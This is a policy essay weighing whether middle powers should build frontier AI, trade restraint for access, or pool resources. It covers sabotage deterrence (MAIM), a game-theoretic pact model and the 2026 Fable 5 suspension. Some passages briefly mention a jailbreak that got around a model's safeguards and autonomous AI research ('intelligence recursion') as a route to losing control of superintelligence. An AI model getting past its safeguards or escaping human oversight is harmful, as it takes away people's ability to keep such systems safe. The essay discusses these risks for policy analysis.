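Building frontier AI could be a poor investment even for those with a fair chance of success. Forethought recommends that middle powers invest in things that powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots, solar panels, batteries and semiconductors. A model that designs a better battery is worth little until someone can manufacture the battery. If several AI companies offer similar models, competition will keep their prices down and leave more of the gain to factory owners. Most factories, skilled workers and established suppliers are outside the United States, so much of the gain could end up there too.

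Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that profits will go mainly to hardware makers and to the firms that deploy models. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) adds that a near-frontier model is good enough for most uses in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping. On this view, a country gains more from using AI widely than from owning the best model.

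A simple inequality shows how well a frontier programme would have to do. Let C be its cost, r the annual return on the same money elsewhere, q the chance that it succeeds, and R what success would be worth to the country each year, including any gain in security. Building is the better investment only if

q × R > r × C.

If a programme costs $500 billion and has a 20% chance of success, and the money could earn 6% a year elsewhere, the annual gain from success (R) would have to exceed $150 billion to justify the investment. The owner of a failed programme could sell or rent out its data centres, which lowers the required gain somewhat, though chips lose value quickly.

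The programme would also use up bargaining power. Leicht expects that a coalition could keep receiving American chips only by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that the American chip industry needs. The coalition could not then use the same threat to get something else, such as access to American models.

The main weakness of this argument is that AI adds value to factories and robots only if their owners can get good AI. A country that built its industry around a foreign model would lose much of that value if the supplier cut it off, which is why Forethought pairs investment with access deals. A company that came to dominate the market could also raise its prices until it took most of the gain. Industrial competition is another problem. Brookings notes that China is already strong in robotics and industrial automation, and advises middle powers to concentrate on critical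 and regulated uses, where reliability and legal control matter more than cost.

Superintelligence might weaken the argument further. If it could design and run new factories in the United States, foreign factories would provide an advantage only until the American ones were ready. Without superintelligence that capable, the argument applies even to a country that could catch up, unless success would be worth an enormous amount. Power stations and factories would also keep much of their value if the leaders stopped building frontier AI.

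### Adding to a shared hazard

A frontier programme could endanger the people who pay for it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes two different views of where the danger in the present race lies. Miles Brundage thinks fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, with worse consequences as AI becomes more capable. Sarah Kreps is more worried by a long period in which states do not know what their rivals can do, and thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. But her argument gives little support for starting a new programme, because everyone else would then have one more rival whose capabilities were uncertain.

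A latecomer has particular reasons to hurry. Its political support may fade before it has results, and handing its research over to AI systems may be the quickest way to close the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and regard it as a plausible way to lose control of superintelligence, since AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight.

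The strength of this argument depends on how much one more developer adds to the total risk. Suppose six leading developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 11.4%. A seventh, equally dangerous developer would raise it to 13.2%. A programme well behind the frontier would probably have a less powerful system, so its chance might be only 0.2%, which would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the total.

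An increase that small can still matter if the catastrophe is human extinction. For a country of 50 million people, it amounts to nearly 90,000 expected deaths among its own citizens. Few governments would knowingly accept a power station with that expected death toll. But the estimate uses an invented probability, and a government might believe that its own system would reduce the danger from the leaders' systems by more than the danger it added.

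The independence assumption also matters. If superintelligence is so hard to control that any developer would fail, the leaders will probably cause the disaster first, and the latecomer will add almost nothing to the risk. The latecomer adds most to the risk if careful developers can control their systems and it is careless. A cautious programme could therefore answer much of this objection, but caution would slow it down and make catching up even less likely.

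A self-interested government has less reason to abstain because of accidents short of extinction, since most of the harm may fall on other countries. In those cases, the hazard argument is mainly a moral one.

### The threat of sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would try to sabotage a rival's AI programme rather than let the rival use AI to achieve lasting dominance. They proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each side refrains from pursuing superintelligence because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt.

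The sabotage would escalate gradually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, the corruption of models and, in more extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that states threaten to stop a programme before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think an intelligence recursion would clearly justify disruption. They also argue that AI programmes are easy to damage, because data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and because most developers have poor security.

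McNamara warned that a small nuclear force invites a first strike, and a smaller actor's frontier AI programme is similar. A middle power would probably have fewer data centres than the United States, so it would be less able to absorb an attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that states weaker than their rivals find it hard to defend themselves, and that the American AI industry is hard to attack effectively because it is large and diverse. Iran has already bombed data centres in smaller states for other reasons, hitting Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

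It is less clear whether anyone would want to attack a middle power's AI programme. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the deterrence proposal into three claims about the United States and China. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25%.

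Delaney says that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals, but the first probability should be much lower for a middle power, because its programme would threaten the leaders' position only if it overtook them. If that probability were 10% and the others stayed the same, the combined figure would fall to about 4%. In the investment example above, a 25% chance of losing an otherwise successful programme would raise the required value of success from $150 billion to $200 billion a year, while a 4% chance would raise it only to about $156 billion.

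Fear of losing control could still give leaders a reason to act against a smaller programme. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion. But an ally would have milder options than bombing. The United States could stop chip sales to Germany or Japan far more easily than it could justify attacking either.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes support the same conclusion. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept serious consequences, and the prospect of retaliation did not reliably deter them. Attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies conflicted,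 or if the state seeking the weapon was highly autocratic. Washington would therefore be unlikely to attack a Canadian programme. Beijing might be more likely to attack a Japanese one, though Japan's alliance with the United States would make an attack riskier.

Sabotage also requires the attacker to notice the programme in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether states could see a rival's progress well enough. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, adds that the proposal's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a programme for long. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold, and that governments could clarify their limits through talks and limited early attacks. A $500 billion programme with gigawatts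 of new data centres would be conspicuous. If costs fell enough to make large data centres unnecessary, a late programme would be more affordable and easier to hide, which would weaken both the futility and sabotage arguments.

The threat must also be believable to keep a country from building. A government that dismissed it would start anyway, and would lose the programme if attacked. The attacker's beliefs about AI matter as much. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of a radical shift in power could tempt states into war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI would not let its owner safely attack a country with well-protected nuclear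 forces. A nuclear-armed leader that accepted this would have less reason to sabotage anyone.

The sabotage argument also conflicts with the futility argument. Nobody has a reason to attack a programme that is clearly going to fail, and one worth attacking must have overcome many of the obstacles Leicht describes. The threat of sabotage therefore matters mainly to a state or coalition that expects to succeed.

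### Who argues for abstention itself

Most writers who advise middle powers against frontier programmes do so because catching up looks unrealistic. Forethought declines to recommend one because catching up would be difficult. *Stop funding national champions, fund benchmarks* objects that a billion-dollar company cannot compete at current prices, and WiredGov says that Britain and Canada will not win the race for larger models. Leicht would even favour building if frontier AI gave its owners decisive power and the United States could not be trusted to supply it. He thinks any reasonable country would then conclude that it needed its own system, however high the cost.

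Some proposals to build AI models are compatible with forgoing frontier AI because they call for cheaper models. Silicon Continent proposes that middle powers pool money for an open model one or two steps behind the best, to keep the market competitive. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* supports national models as a fallback that no foreign supplier can switch off, but puts access to American frontier AI first.

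*Against racing to AGI*, Brundage, and Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to arguing for abstention itself, since their objections would apply even to a programme that could succeed. But they focus mainly on the United States and China, and their remedies involve restraint by more than one side. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence could slow both rivals, Brundage wants common standards with verification, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to international agreements.

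## The case for abstaining in exchange for access and protection

A smaller actor that would gain by building frontier AI can still do better by agreeing not to, if it gets enough in return. If building would leave a country one unit better off than simply staying out, a deal giving it access worth two units would make restraint the better choice. But if building would leave the country worse off, it will probably stay out without a deal, and the leader in AI has little reason to offer anything. A deal therefore needs a smaller actor that might really build and a leader that wants to prevent this. The leader must also keep its side of the deal after the smaller actor has stopped trying to build.

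### A pact that enforces itself

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain of this kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making weapons.

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units. Both want to be first to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but neither knows how much knowledge it requires. Each round has four steps:

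1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a probability ν of discovering one new unit of knowledge. It also has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident, which costs both states λ.
3. Each discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being the breakthrough, which ends the race.
4. The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to give to the other.

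A unit of knowledge is worth α per round to a state if only that state has it. If both states have it, each gets α/2, so the leader loses half the value of any unit it shares. The state that makes the breakthrough gains τ in every later round, and the other loses κ. Knowledge received from the leader carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it keeps the breakthrough to itself and gives the laggard one older unit. If the leader has 12 units and the laggard has 10, and the leader discovers a thirteenth, it hands over the eleventh, so the gap stays at two.

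The two states can enforce the pact themselves, without a court or police force. If the leader withholds a unit of knowledge, or the laggard starts research, the pact ends for good and they go back to competing. A leader that cheats keeps the full value of its discoveries, but it may face a rival that could overtake it and cause more accidents. A laggard that cheats gets a chance at the breakthrough, but it has to pay for its own research, suffers more accidents and loses the free knowledge. The pact holds if each state would lose more than it gained by cheating.

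### Why the gap matters

Stafford and Trager call it the Hopeless Laggard effect when a large enough gap between leader and laggard prevents a race. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without payment. If they are worth more, it may keep researching however far behind it is, but the leader may still pay it to stop because the laggard's accidents would harm both of them.

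If ordinary advances are more valuable still, a large gap makes the pact fail, because a leader that feels safe stops sharing. In one numerical example, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 per round and losing costs 4. The pact then holds at only one gap:

| Gap in units of knowledge | Laggard | Leader | Result |
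|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the pact | Shares | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would accept the pact | Prefers not to share | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other numbers, the pact can hold at several neighbouring gaps. Lower stakes can prevent the pact. If the harm from losing is only 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never share because it would have too little to fear from a race. The pact also fails at every gap if ordinary advances are too valuable.

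Most middle powers are probably too far behind to fall within this range. Even Leicht's hypothetical coalition would need about two years to catch up. The United States therefore has little reason to pay Canada, for example, not to overtake it. It might still pay if it feared accidents in a Canadian programme, or if Canada had something else to offer. The model fits the rivalry between the United States and China better, since Chinese developers are much closer behind.

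### Paying in knowledge or money

A leader could offer money instead, but the prospect of payments ending can prevent a deal. While the laggard abstains, its knowledge stops growing, so the gap widens and the leader has less and less to fear. At some point the leader could stop paying without starting a race. The laggard would anticipate this and resume research just before then, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. Both can repeat this reasoning until they conclude that the deal would fail, so they never make it. A single large payment would not solve the problem, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research.

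Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to start again. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work. Sharing knowledge works better when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is still far off.

This distinction is a problem for most AI proposals, which offer the use of a model over the internet. Stafford and Trager mention this option as another way for a leader to compensate a laggard without sharing how the technology works. The laggard learns how to apply the model but little about how to build one, so its threat to re-enter the race weakens as the frontier advances, much as it would if the leader paid in cash.

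The pact can survive imperfect monitoring of the laggard if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or accidents are very harmful. A laggard that researches secretly must reveal its discoveries to use them, and an accident would expose its research. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead hand over one unit at fixed intervals. This version can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a long time may have nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

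The model gives the laggard the least assurance of protection after the breakthrough. The laggard accepts that it will lose the race, and κ, the harm it suffers from losing, could be enormous if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. The leader could promise to share the benefits or leave the laggard alone, but the pact makes such promises credible only while the laggard can still threaten to race, which it could no longer do after the breakthrough.

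### The nuclear exchange of technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Other states objected that this would permanently divide countries into those with nuclear weapons and those without. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of these states could build a bomb within a decade, so their signatures mattered.

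The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967. Article III said that inspections must not hamper members' economic or technological development. Article IV committed all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade. According to Stafford and Trager, he argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over other governments. Swango himself records that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join such an unequal system without getting something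 in return. Help became more closely tied to membership after India's nuclear test in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments from their customers.

Whether the exchange reduced the spread of weapons is less clear. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, because much of the knowledge also applies to weapons. One of those studies also finds that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. But membership may not have caused this restraint, since governments that did not want a bomb may have been more willing to join.

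Access to AI differs from access to civil nuclear technology in two ways. A reactor is no substitute for a bomb, so a state that feared attack also needed military protection. Access to a frontier model provides much of what a state would want from its own model, which makes the AI offer more attractive. But a supplier can switch off a hosted model within hours, while a reactor can run for months or years on the fuel it already has.

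### What the two sides would exchange

Proposals to spread the gains from AI more widely usually go under the name of benefit sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources needed for AI, access to AI systems, and the money they earn. A bargain for restraint could also include safety knowledge and help with defence. These goods differ in how much remains if the leader breaks its promise:

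| The leader offers | The smaller actor gains | What remains after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | The best available capability at once | Almost nothing |
| Chips and data centres | The means to run models at home | The existing chips, without replacements |
| A share of revenue | Money to spend on anything | Whatever it has saved |
| Safety knowledge | Fewer accidents of its own | All of it, though it becomes dated |
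| Help with cyber defence | Repaired flaws in its software | The repairs, but no help with new flaws |

Safety knowledge is the easiest of these for a leader to promise sincerely, because the leader also benefits if others have fewer accidents. The IAEA runs a network that passes nuclear safety lessons from experienced countries to newcomers for the same reason. But a state that has renounced frontier AI needs only part of this knowledge, since much of it is about training frontier models. Help with cyber defence is more valuable to such a state. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

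Leicht's *Import Imperatives* gives the most detailed advice on how to buy access. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the major developers. Each agreement would set out what the government receives and guarantee terms for companies that sign their own contracts. He regards ordinary subscriptions as too unreliable for something so important, because young companies often change their prices and products.

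Leicht distinguishes three risks for importers. A supplier might raise its prices or quietly offer a weaker model. The remedy is software that lets customers switch suppliers, which helps only while several suppliers are competitive. A supplier might also ration computing power, as oil producers restrict output, to raise prices or free chips for training. Buying from data centres in several countries reduces this risk, but importers cannot stockpile AI capability as they can oil. Finally, the supplier's government could stop access altogether. Leicht would run the most sensitive national systems on secure domestic machines and maintain a shared fallback developer, such as Mistral, whose models are somewhat behind the frontier. He does not think a country can remove this risk entirely, because always running its economy on its own models and chips would be too expensive in normal times.

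In return, governments could offer data centre sites, energy, industrial equipment or diplomatic support. A promise not to build is rarely their main offer, since Leicht thinks most middle powers could not build a frontier model anyway. His import deals are therefore more like trade agreements than Stafford and Trager's pact, and the buyer cannot enforce them by threatening to race.

### The suspension of Fable 5

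The June 2026 cut-off tested how secure such access is. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the American government and the UK AI Security Institute before release.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, but its other models stayed available.

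The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties in the letter. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards.

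Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws as Fable had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position within two days.

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted by Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that these partners included more than 100 companies and institutions. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and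 the public regained Fable 5 on 1 July, after nearly three weeks without it. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for international partners when the controls ended.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised to give the American government earlier access to new models, information about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Foreign customers had lost access too, but no foreign government was a party to the settlement.

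The order's legal basis was new. For years, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person had no precedent on these grounds. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. An ally that had studied American export law before June would have had little reason to expect the order.

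The episode offers supporters of access deals some comfort. The government did not use the cut-off to extract anything from allies, and it reversed the decision quickly. American users also lost Fable 5, which created strong domestic pressure to restore it. In *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Chatham House expected many allies to welcome the reversal, though it called Washington's approach volatile. But the lack of hostile intent exposes a weakness in Stafford and Trager's pact, which deters a leader from cheating by making it fear the laggard's response. That fear does little to restrain officials who act within hours over a security scare and are hardly thinking about the laggard.

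The episode also showed that a government can stop a developer from serving foreign customers even when the developer wants to, as Anthropic did. Foreign customers can therefore rely on a developer's promise only as far as its government is willing to let the developer keep it.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A smaller actor can still use an open-weight model during a cut-off, but the model's value depends on how far it trails the best closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported a range of four to eight months. Both estimates came before Fable 5, and the wide gap on Artificial Analysis's newer tests suggests that the true lag may be longer.

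A short lag would make a cut-off like the one in June tolerable for most users. A translation service or a tax office could work for three weeks with a six-month-old model if it had already installed the model and had enough chips. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could match Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. But those flaws were minor, so the finding is weak evidence of how well Kimi K2.7 would replace Fable 5 on harder work.

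The fallback is weakest in cyber defence and close commercial competition, where users need to keep up with a rival. Leicht expects attackers to get near-leading capabilities from stolen, jailbroken or open models. A defender that has lost access to the best model might then face attackers who are at least as well equipped.

The supply of new open models could also stop. American developers struggle to earn money from models they give away. Chinese developers release theirs for now, but Leicht doubts that other countries can count on this once they depend on the models. An installed copy would still run, but one that was six months behind the frontier when releases stopped would be eighteen months behind a year later. Open models are therefore better protection against a short interruption than against a lasting one.

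### Making access harder to withdraw

A safeguard can make access more valuable by reducing either the chance of a cut-off or the damage it would do. Let v be the yearly value of access, p the chance of a cut-off in a given year and L the loss it would cause. The net value of access is then about v − pL a year. If v is 10, p is 10% and L is 40, the net value is 6. A fallback that halves L raises it to 8, as does a guarantee that halves p. Both v and L grow as a country builds more of its economy on the model, so safeguards matter more over time.

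A country could ask the developer to run its model in a domestic data centre, which would protect it against rationing and cable failures. But the June order also covered transfers within a country, so a developer hosting Mythos 5 in Germany would still have needed a licence to serve Germans. A state that held its own copy of the model could physically keep using it if access were cut off, but would no longer receive updates. Developers have good reason to refuse such copies, because each one gives thieves another chance to steal the model.

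American rules also apply to chips after they are exported. On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it presented as a way to stop restricted users from renting computing power in third countries (BIS 2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule limits how companies may use exported chips and binds data centre operators outside the United States. Its main target is Chinese customers, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it also introduces licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned recipients. A middle power that hosts models at home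 may therefore still need US permission to expand.

A contract can fix prices, require notice of changes and help a customer move to another supplier, but it cannot make a company break its own country's law. Even if a customer won compensation, it would arrive long after access was cut off, and the June order lasted only 18 days. An agreement between governments would bind the party that can order a cut-off. It could require consultation beforehand, set a published standard for when a cut-off is justified, and treat allied users like American ones. Anthropic has asked for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models. But governments usually insist on exceptions for national security, which was the ground Lutnick gave.

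A country can buy AI from several companies so that losing one does not leave it without AI. This helps less if all the companies answer to one government. During the Fable suspension, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the US government's request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to making this kind of access process the long-term default. A Chinese supplier would give the country a source independent of the US government, though that supplier would answer to the Chinese government.

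**Mutual dependence.** A country that supplies something the leader needs, such as chipmaking machines, power or data centres, could threaten to withhold it if the leader cuts off access. This is the closest substitute for the threat that enforces Stafford and Trager's pact, and it does not require a frontier programme. But the leader can shut off a hosted model at once, while a chip factory can keep using the machines it already has. Withholding exports would also hurt the country's own firms and might provoke retaliation. A government would hesitate to do this over a three-week suspension, so the threat is most useful against a long or deliberate cut-off.

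A smaller actor could also keep some ability to build. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could return to the race. A government that closes its laboratories and lets its researchers leave therefore loses its means of enforcing the bargain, even though it has kept its own side. Leicht's fallback developer would preserve some of its researchers' skills. But the leader might see the fallback as a disguised frontier programme, so the two sides would have to agree on how capable it could become.

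## The case for building a frontier system alone or jointly

Access deals and fallback models still leave a country exposed to foreign governments' decisions. Supporters of building consider this exposure too dangerous if the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. De Gaulle made a similar argument about nuclear weapons when he doubted the American security guarantee. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 prompted the fullest version of this argument for AI.

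### The premises of "The Moonshot"

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote *The Moonshot* within days of the suspension. Leicht reasons from three premises:

1. The best AI systems are so much better than the rest that owning one confers decisive economic and military power.
2. No ally can rely on the United States to supply them.
3. The only proven way to build one is the leaders' way, with enormous computing power and very expensive researchers.

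If all three are true, a state must build its own frontier system or be at the mercy of those who have one. Leicht, who counts himself among the critics, says that nobody disputes this logic, only the premises. Models a few months behind might be good enough, Washington might be more dependable than it looks, or a new technical approach might let latecomers catch up. But he thinks the evidence increasingly favours the first two premises.

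The essay seems to contradict Leicht's earlier work. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he considered catching up unrealistic, and in February 2026 he advised governments to import frontier AI. He then grew less confident about access to it. In March, Leicht (2026) discussed how American allies might lure away a frontier developer, and in May he predicted that access would soon be scarce and selective.

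In "The Moonshot", he went only one step further, arguing that building would be right if access failed. He presents the essay both as a plan and as a possible demonstration that the plan could never work. On 19 June he told 80,000 Hours that he still preferred to trade data centres for access, and that the project would probably never happen. In August he was making the same case for data centres to Australians, according to *New Stop the World episode*, a podcast note from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

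### What a lead would be worth

Leicht accepts that a lead of a few months matters little in most industries today. If an American company finds a better material a few months before a European one, but both need two years to get a product off the production line, the head start is small. He expects this to change as AI speeds up research and manufacturing. The leader could test a product sooner, feed the results back into its AI and start on the next version while the follower was still working on the first. It might also patent discoveries before the follower reached them.

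The faster AI capability grows, the more a given lag matters. If capability doubles every D months, a follower L months behind has 2^(−L/D) of the leader's capability. With a six-month lag, that is 84% if capability doubles every two years, 50% if it doubles every six months, and about 13% if it doubles every two months.

Anthropic, a leading developer, also believes that a lead would be valuable. Writing about competition with China, it claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a lead that large by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells frontier models and was arguing for measures against its Chinese competitors.

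Others reject the first premise. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) ridicules the idea that frontier models are at the core of all economic value. The military version of the premise is also uncertain. Leicht's earlier article in AI Frontiers, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, describes both great powers as internally split over whether the race will end in military confrontation.

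A country without frontier AI could still benefit from better and cheaper American products. Leicht agrees that this would probably be good for Europeans at first, but he worries about their relative power, since a country can grow richer while becoming less able to refuse American demands over trade, land or military bases. This worry depends on the American lead lasting for years. If followers kept catching up, the United States would have only short periods to exploit its lead.

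### How unreliable is the supplier?

Leicht argues that economic incentives do not really constrain the current American government, because it acts on personal loyalties and short-term domestic concerns. An ally could therefore make itself useful to the United States and still lose access.

Yet in the 80,000 Hours interview he called the Fable suspension a "red herring" in judging the access deals he favours. Those deals would guarantee foreign customers the same commercial access as American ones, and on 19 June nobody had access to Fable. A week later, the American government began restoring access to the more powerful Mythos 5, starting with American organisations. His deals are meant to prevent such unequal treatment, so the way access was restored weakened his reassurance and strengthened the second premise.

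A supplier can also do harm without cutting off access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* warns that a supplier could build its own values into the model. The problem is worst in public services because, unlike a company that can change suppliers, citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on foreign AI.

The second premise appears to apply to China too. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) notes that Chinese developers must register their models with the state before public release, which gives Beijing a power comparable to Washington's.

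### Three kinds of "sovereign" model

People use "sovereign AI" for models that solve very different problems, and they often use an argument for one kind to support another.

| Model | What it protects against | What it does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | Exclusion from the best systems | Loss of foreign chips |
| A few months behind | A sudden loss of foreign models | A rival that turns a short lead into lasting dominance |
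| Built for a national language | Poor fit with local language, law and customs | Loss of the most advanced capabilities |

The Atlantic Council article mixes two arguments, neither of which by itself requires a frontier model. The first is that a healthcare AI calibrated on American clinical data will mislead patients in Amman. A developer could address this by training an existing open-weight model further on suitable data. The second is that one government can make a model unavailable everywhere. Protection against this requires a model that no foreign government can switch off.

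Many governments would settle for a model a few months behind, but Leicht told 80,000 Hours that this could mean two things. One is an independent developer that is slower than the leaders. It would cost almost as much as a frontier developer and would never have the best model to sell. The other is a developer that learns from the leaders' models, partly through distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). This is cheaper, but it works only while the leaders let outsiders use their best models.

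He adds that neither would help in the situation that worries him most, where a four-month lead is enough for the United States to gain lasting power. A state that is always four months behind would then have paid for a model and still be exposed. This is a good argument against relying on such a model for military security, but a weak one against keeping it as insurance for ordinary civilian use.

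*A Blueprint* also objects to relying on open-weight models because Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses, and because governments may stop the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. The paper predicts that high fixed costs will push the market towards a natural monopoly, leaving followers ever further behind. The present market shows little sign of this, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all close to the top of the rankings.

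Leicht points out that publishing near-frontier models would also give terrorists and hostile governments each new American capability within months, so American defenders would have only that long to prepare. The United States would therefore have security reasons to oppose the project, as well as a commercial interest in protecting the companies whose products it would undercut.

### Who would pay and who would control the model

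*A Blueprint* argues that very few middle powers could sustain a frontier programme alone, and that those few would need something like a war economy, which would be politically untenable. Most serious proposals are therefore for joint programmes, though they differ on what to build.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would control the model | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Member governments, with all the money committed at the start | One company answering to them | A frontier model |
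| *A Blueprint* | Members, in money, chips, data or staff | For the founders to decide | A model at or near the frontier |
| ECFR | The EU, with partners paying to use its data centres | Not specified | Cheaper routes to the frontier |
| Brookings | Joint European borrowing, other members and private investors | Members, for models built on a shared base | Independence in critical industries |

In Leicht's version, the company would copy the leading developers as closely as possible. Governments would put their money into a single fund on the first day and could not withdraw it. Each would appoint one representative to translate between politicians and engineers, and the company would otherwise run itself. Finance ministries would object that the company had no clear way of earning the money back. Leicht replies that governments would have to see a frontier model the way they see a warplane,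 as an asset that nobody expects to make a profit.

*A Blueprint*, by 29 researchers and policy specialists including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposes a few shared research sites and contributions modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each member's access would reflect what it contributes. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Ten countries could share one $6.6 billion training run for $660 million each. Each would then pay to run the model for its own users, as it would have to do anyway.

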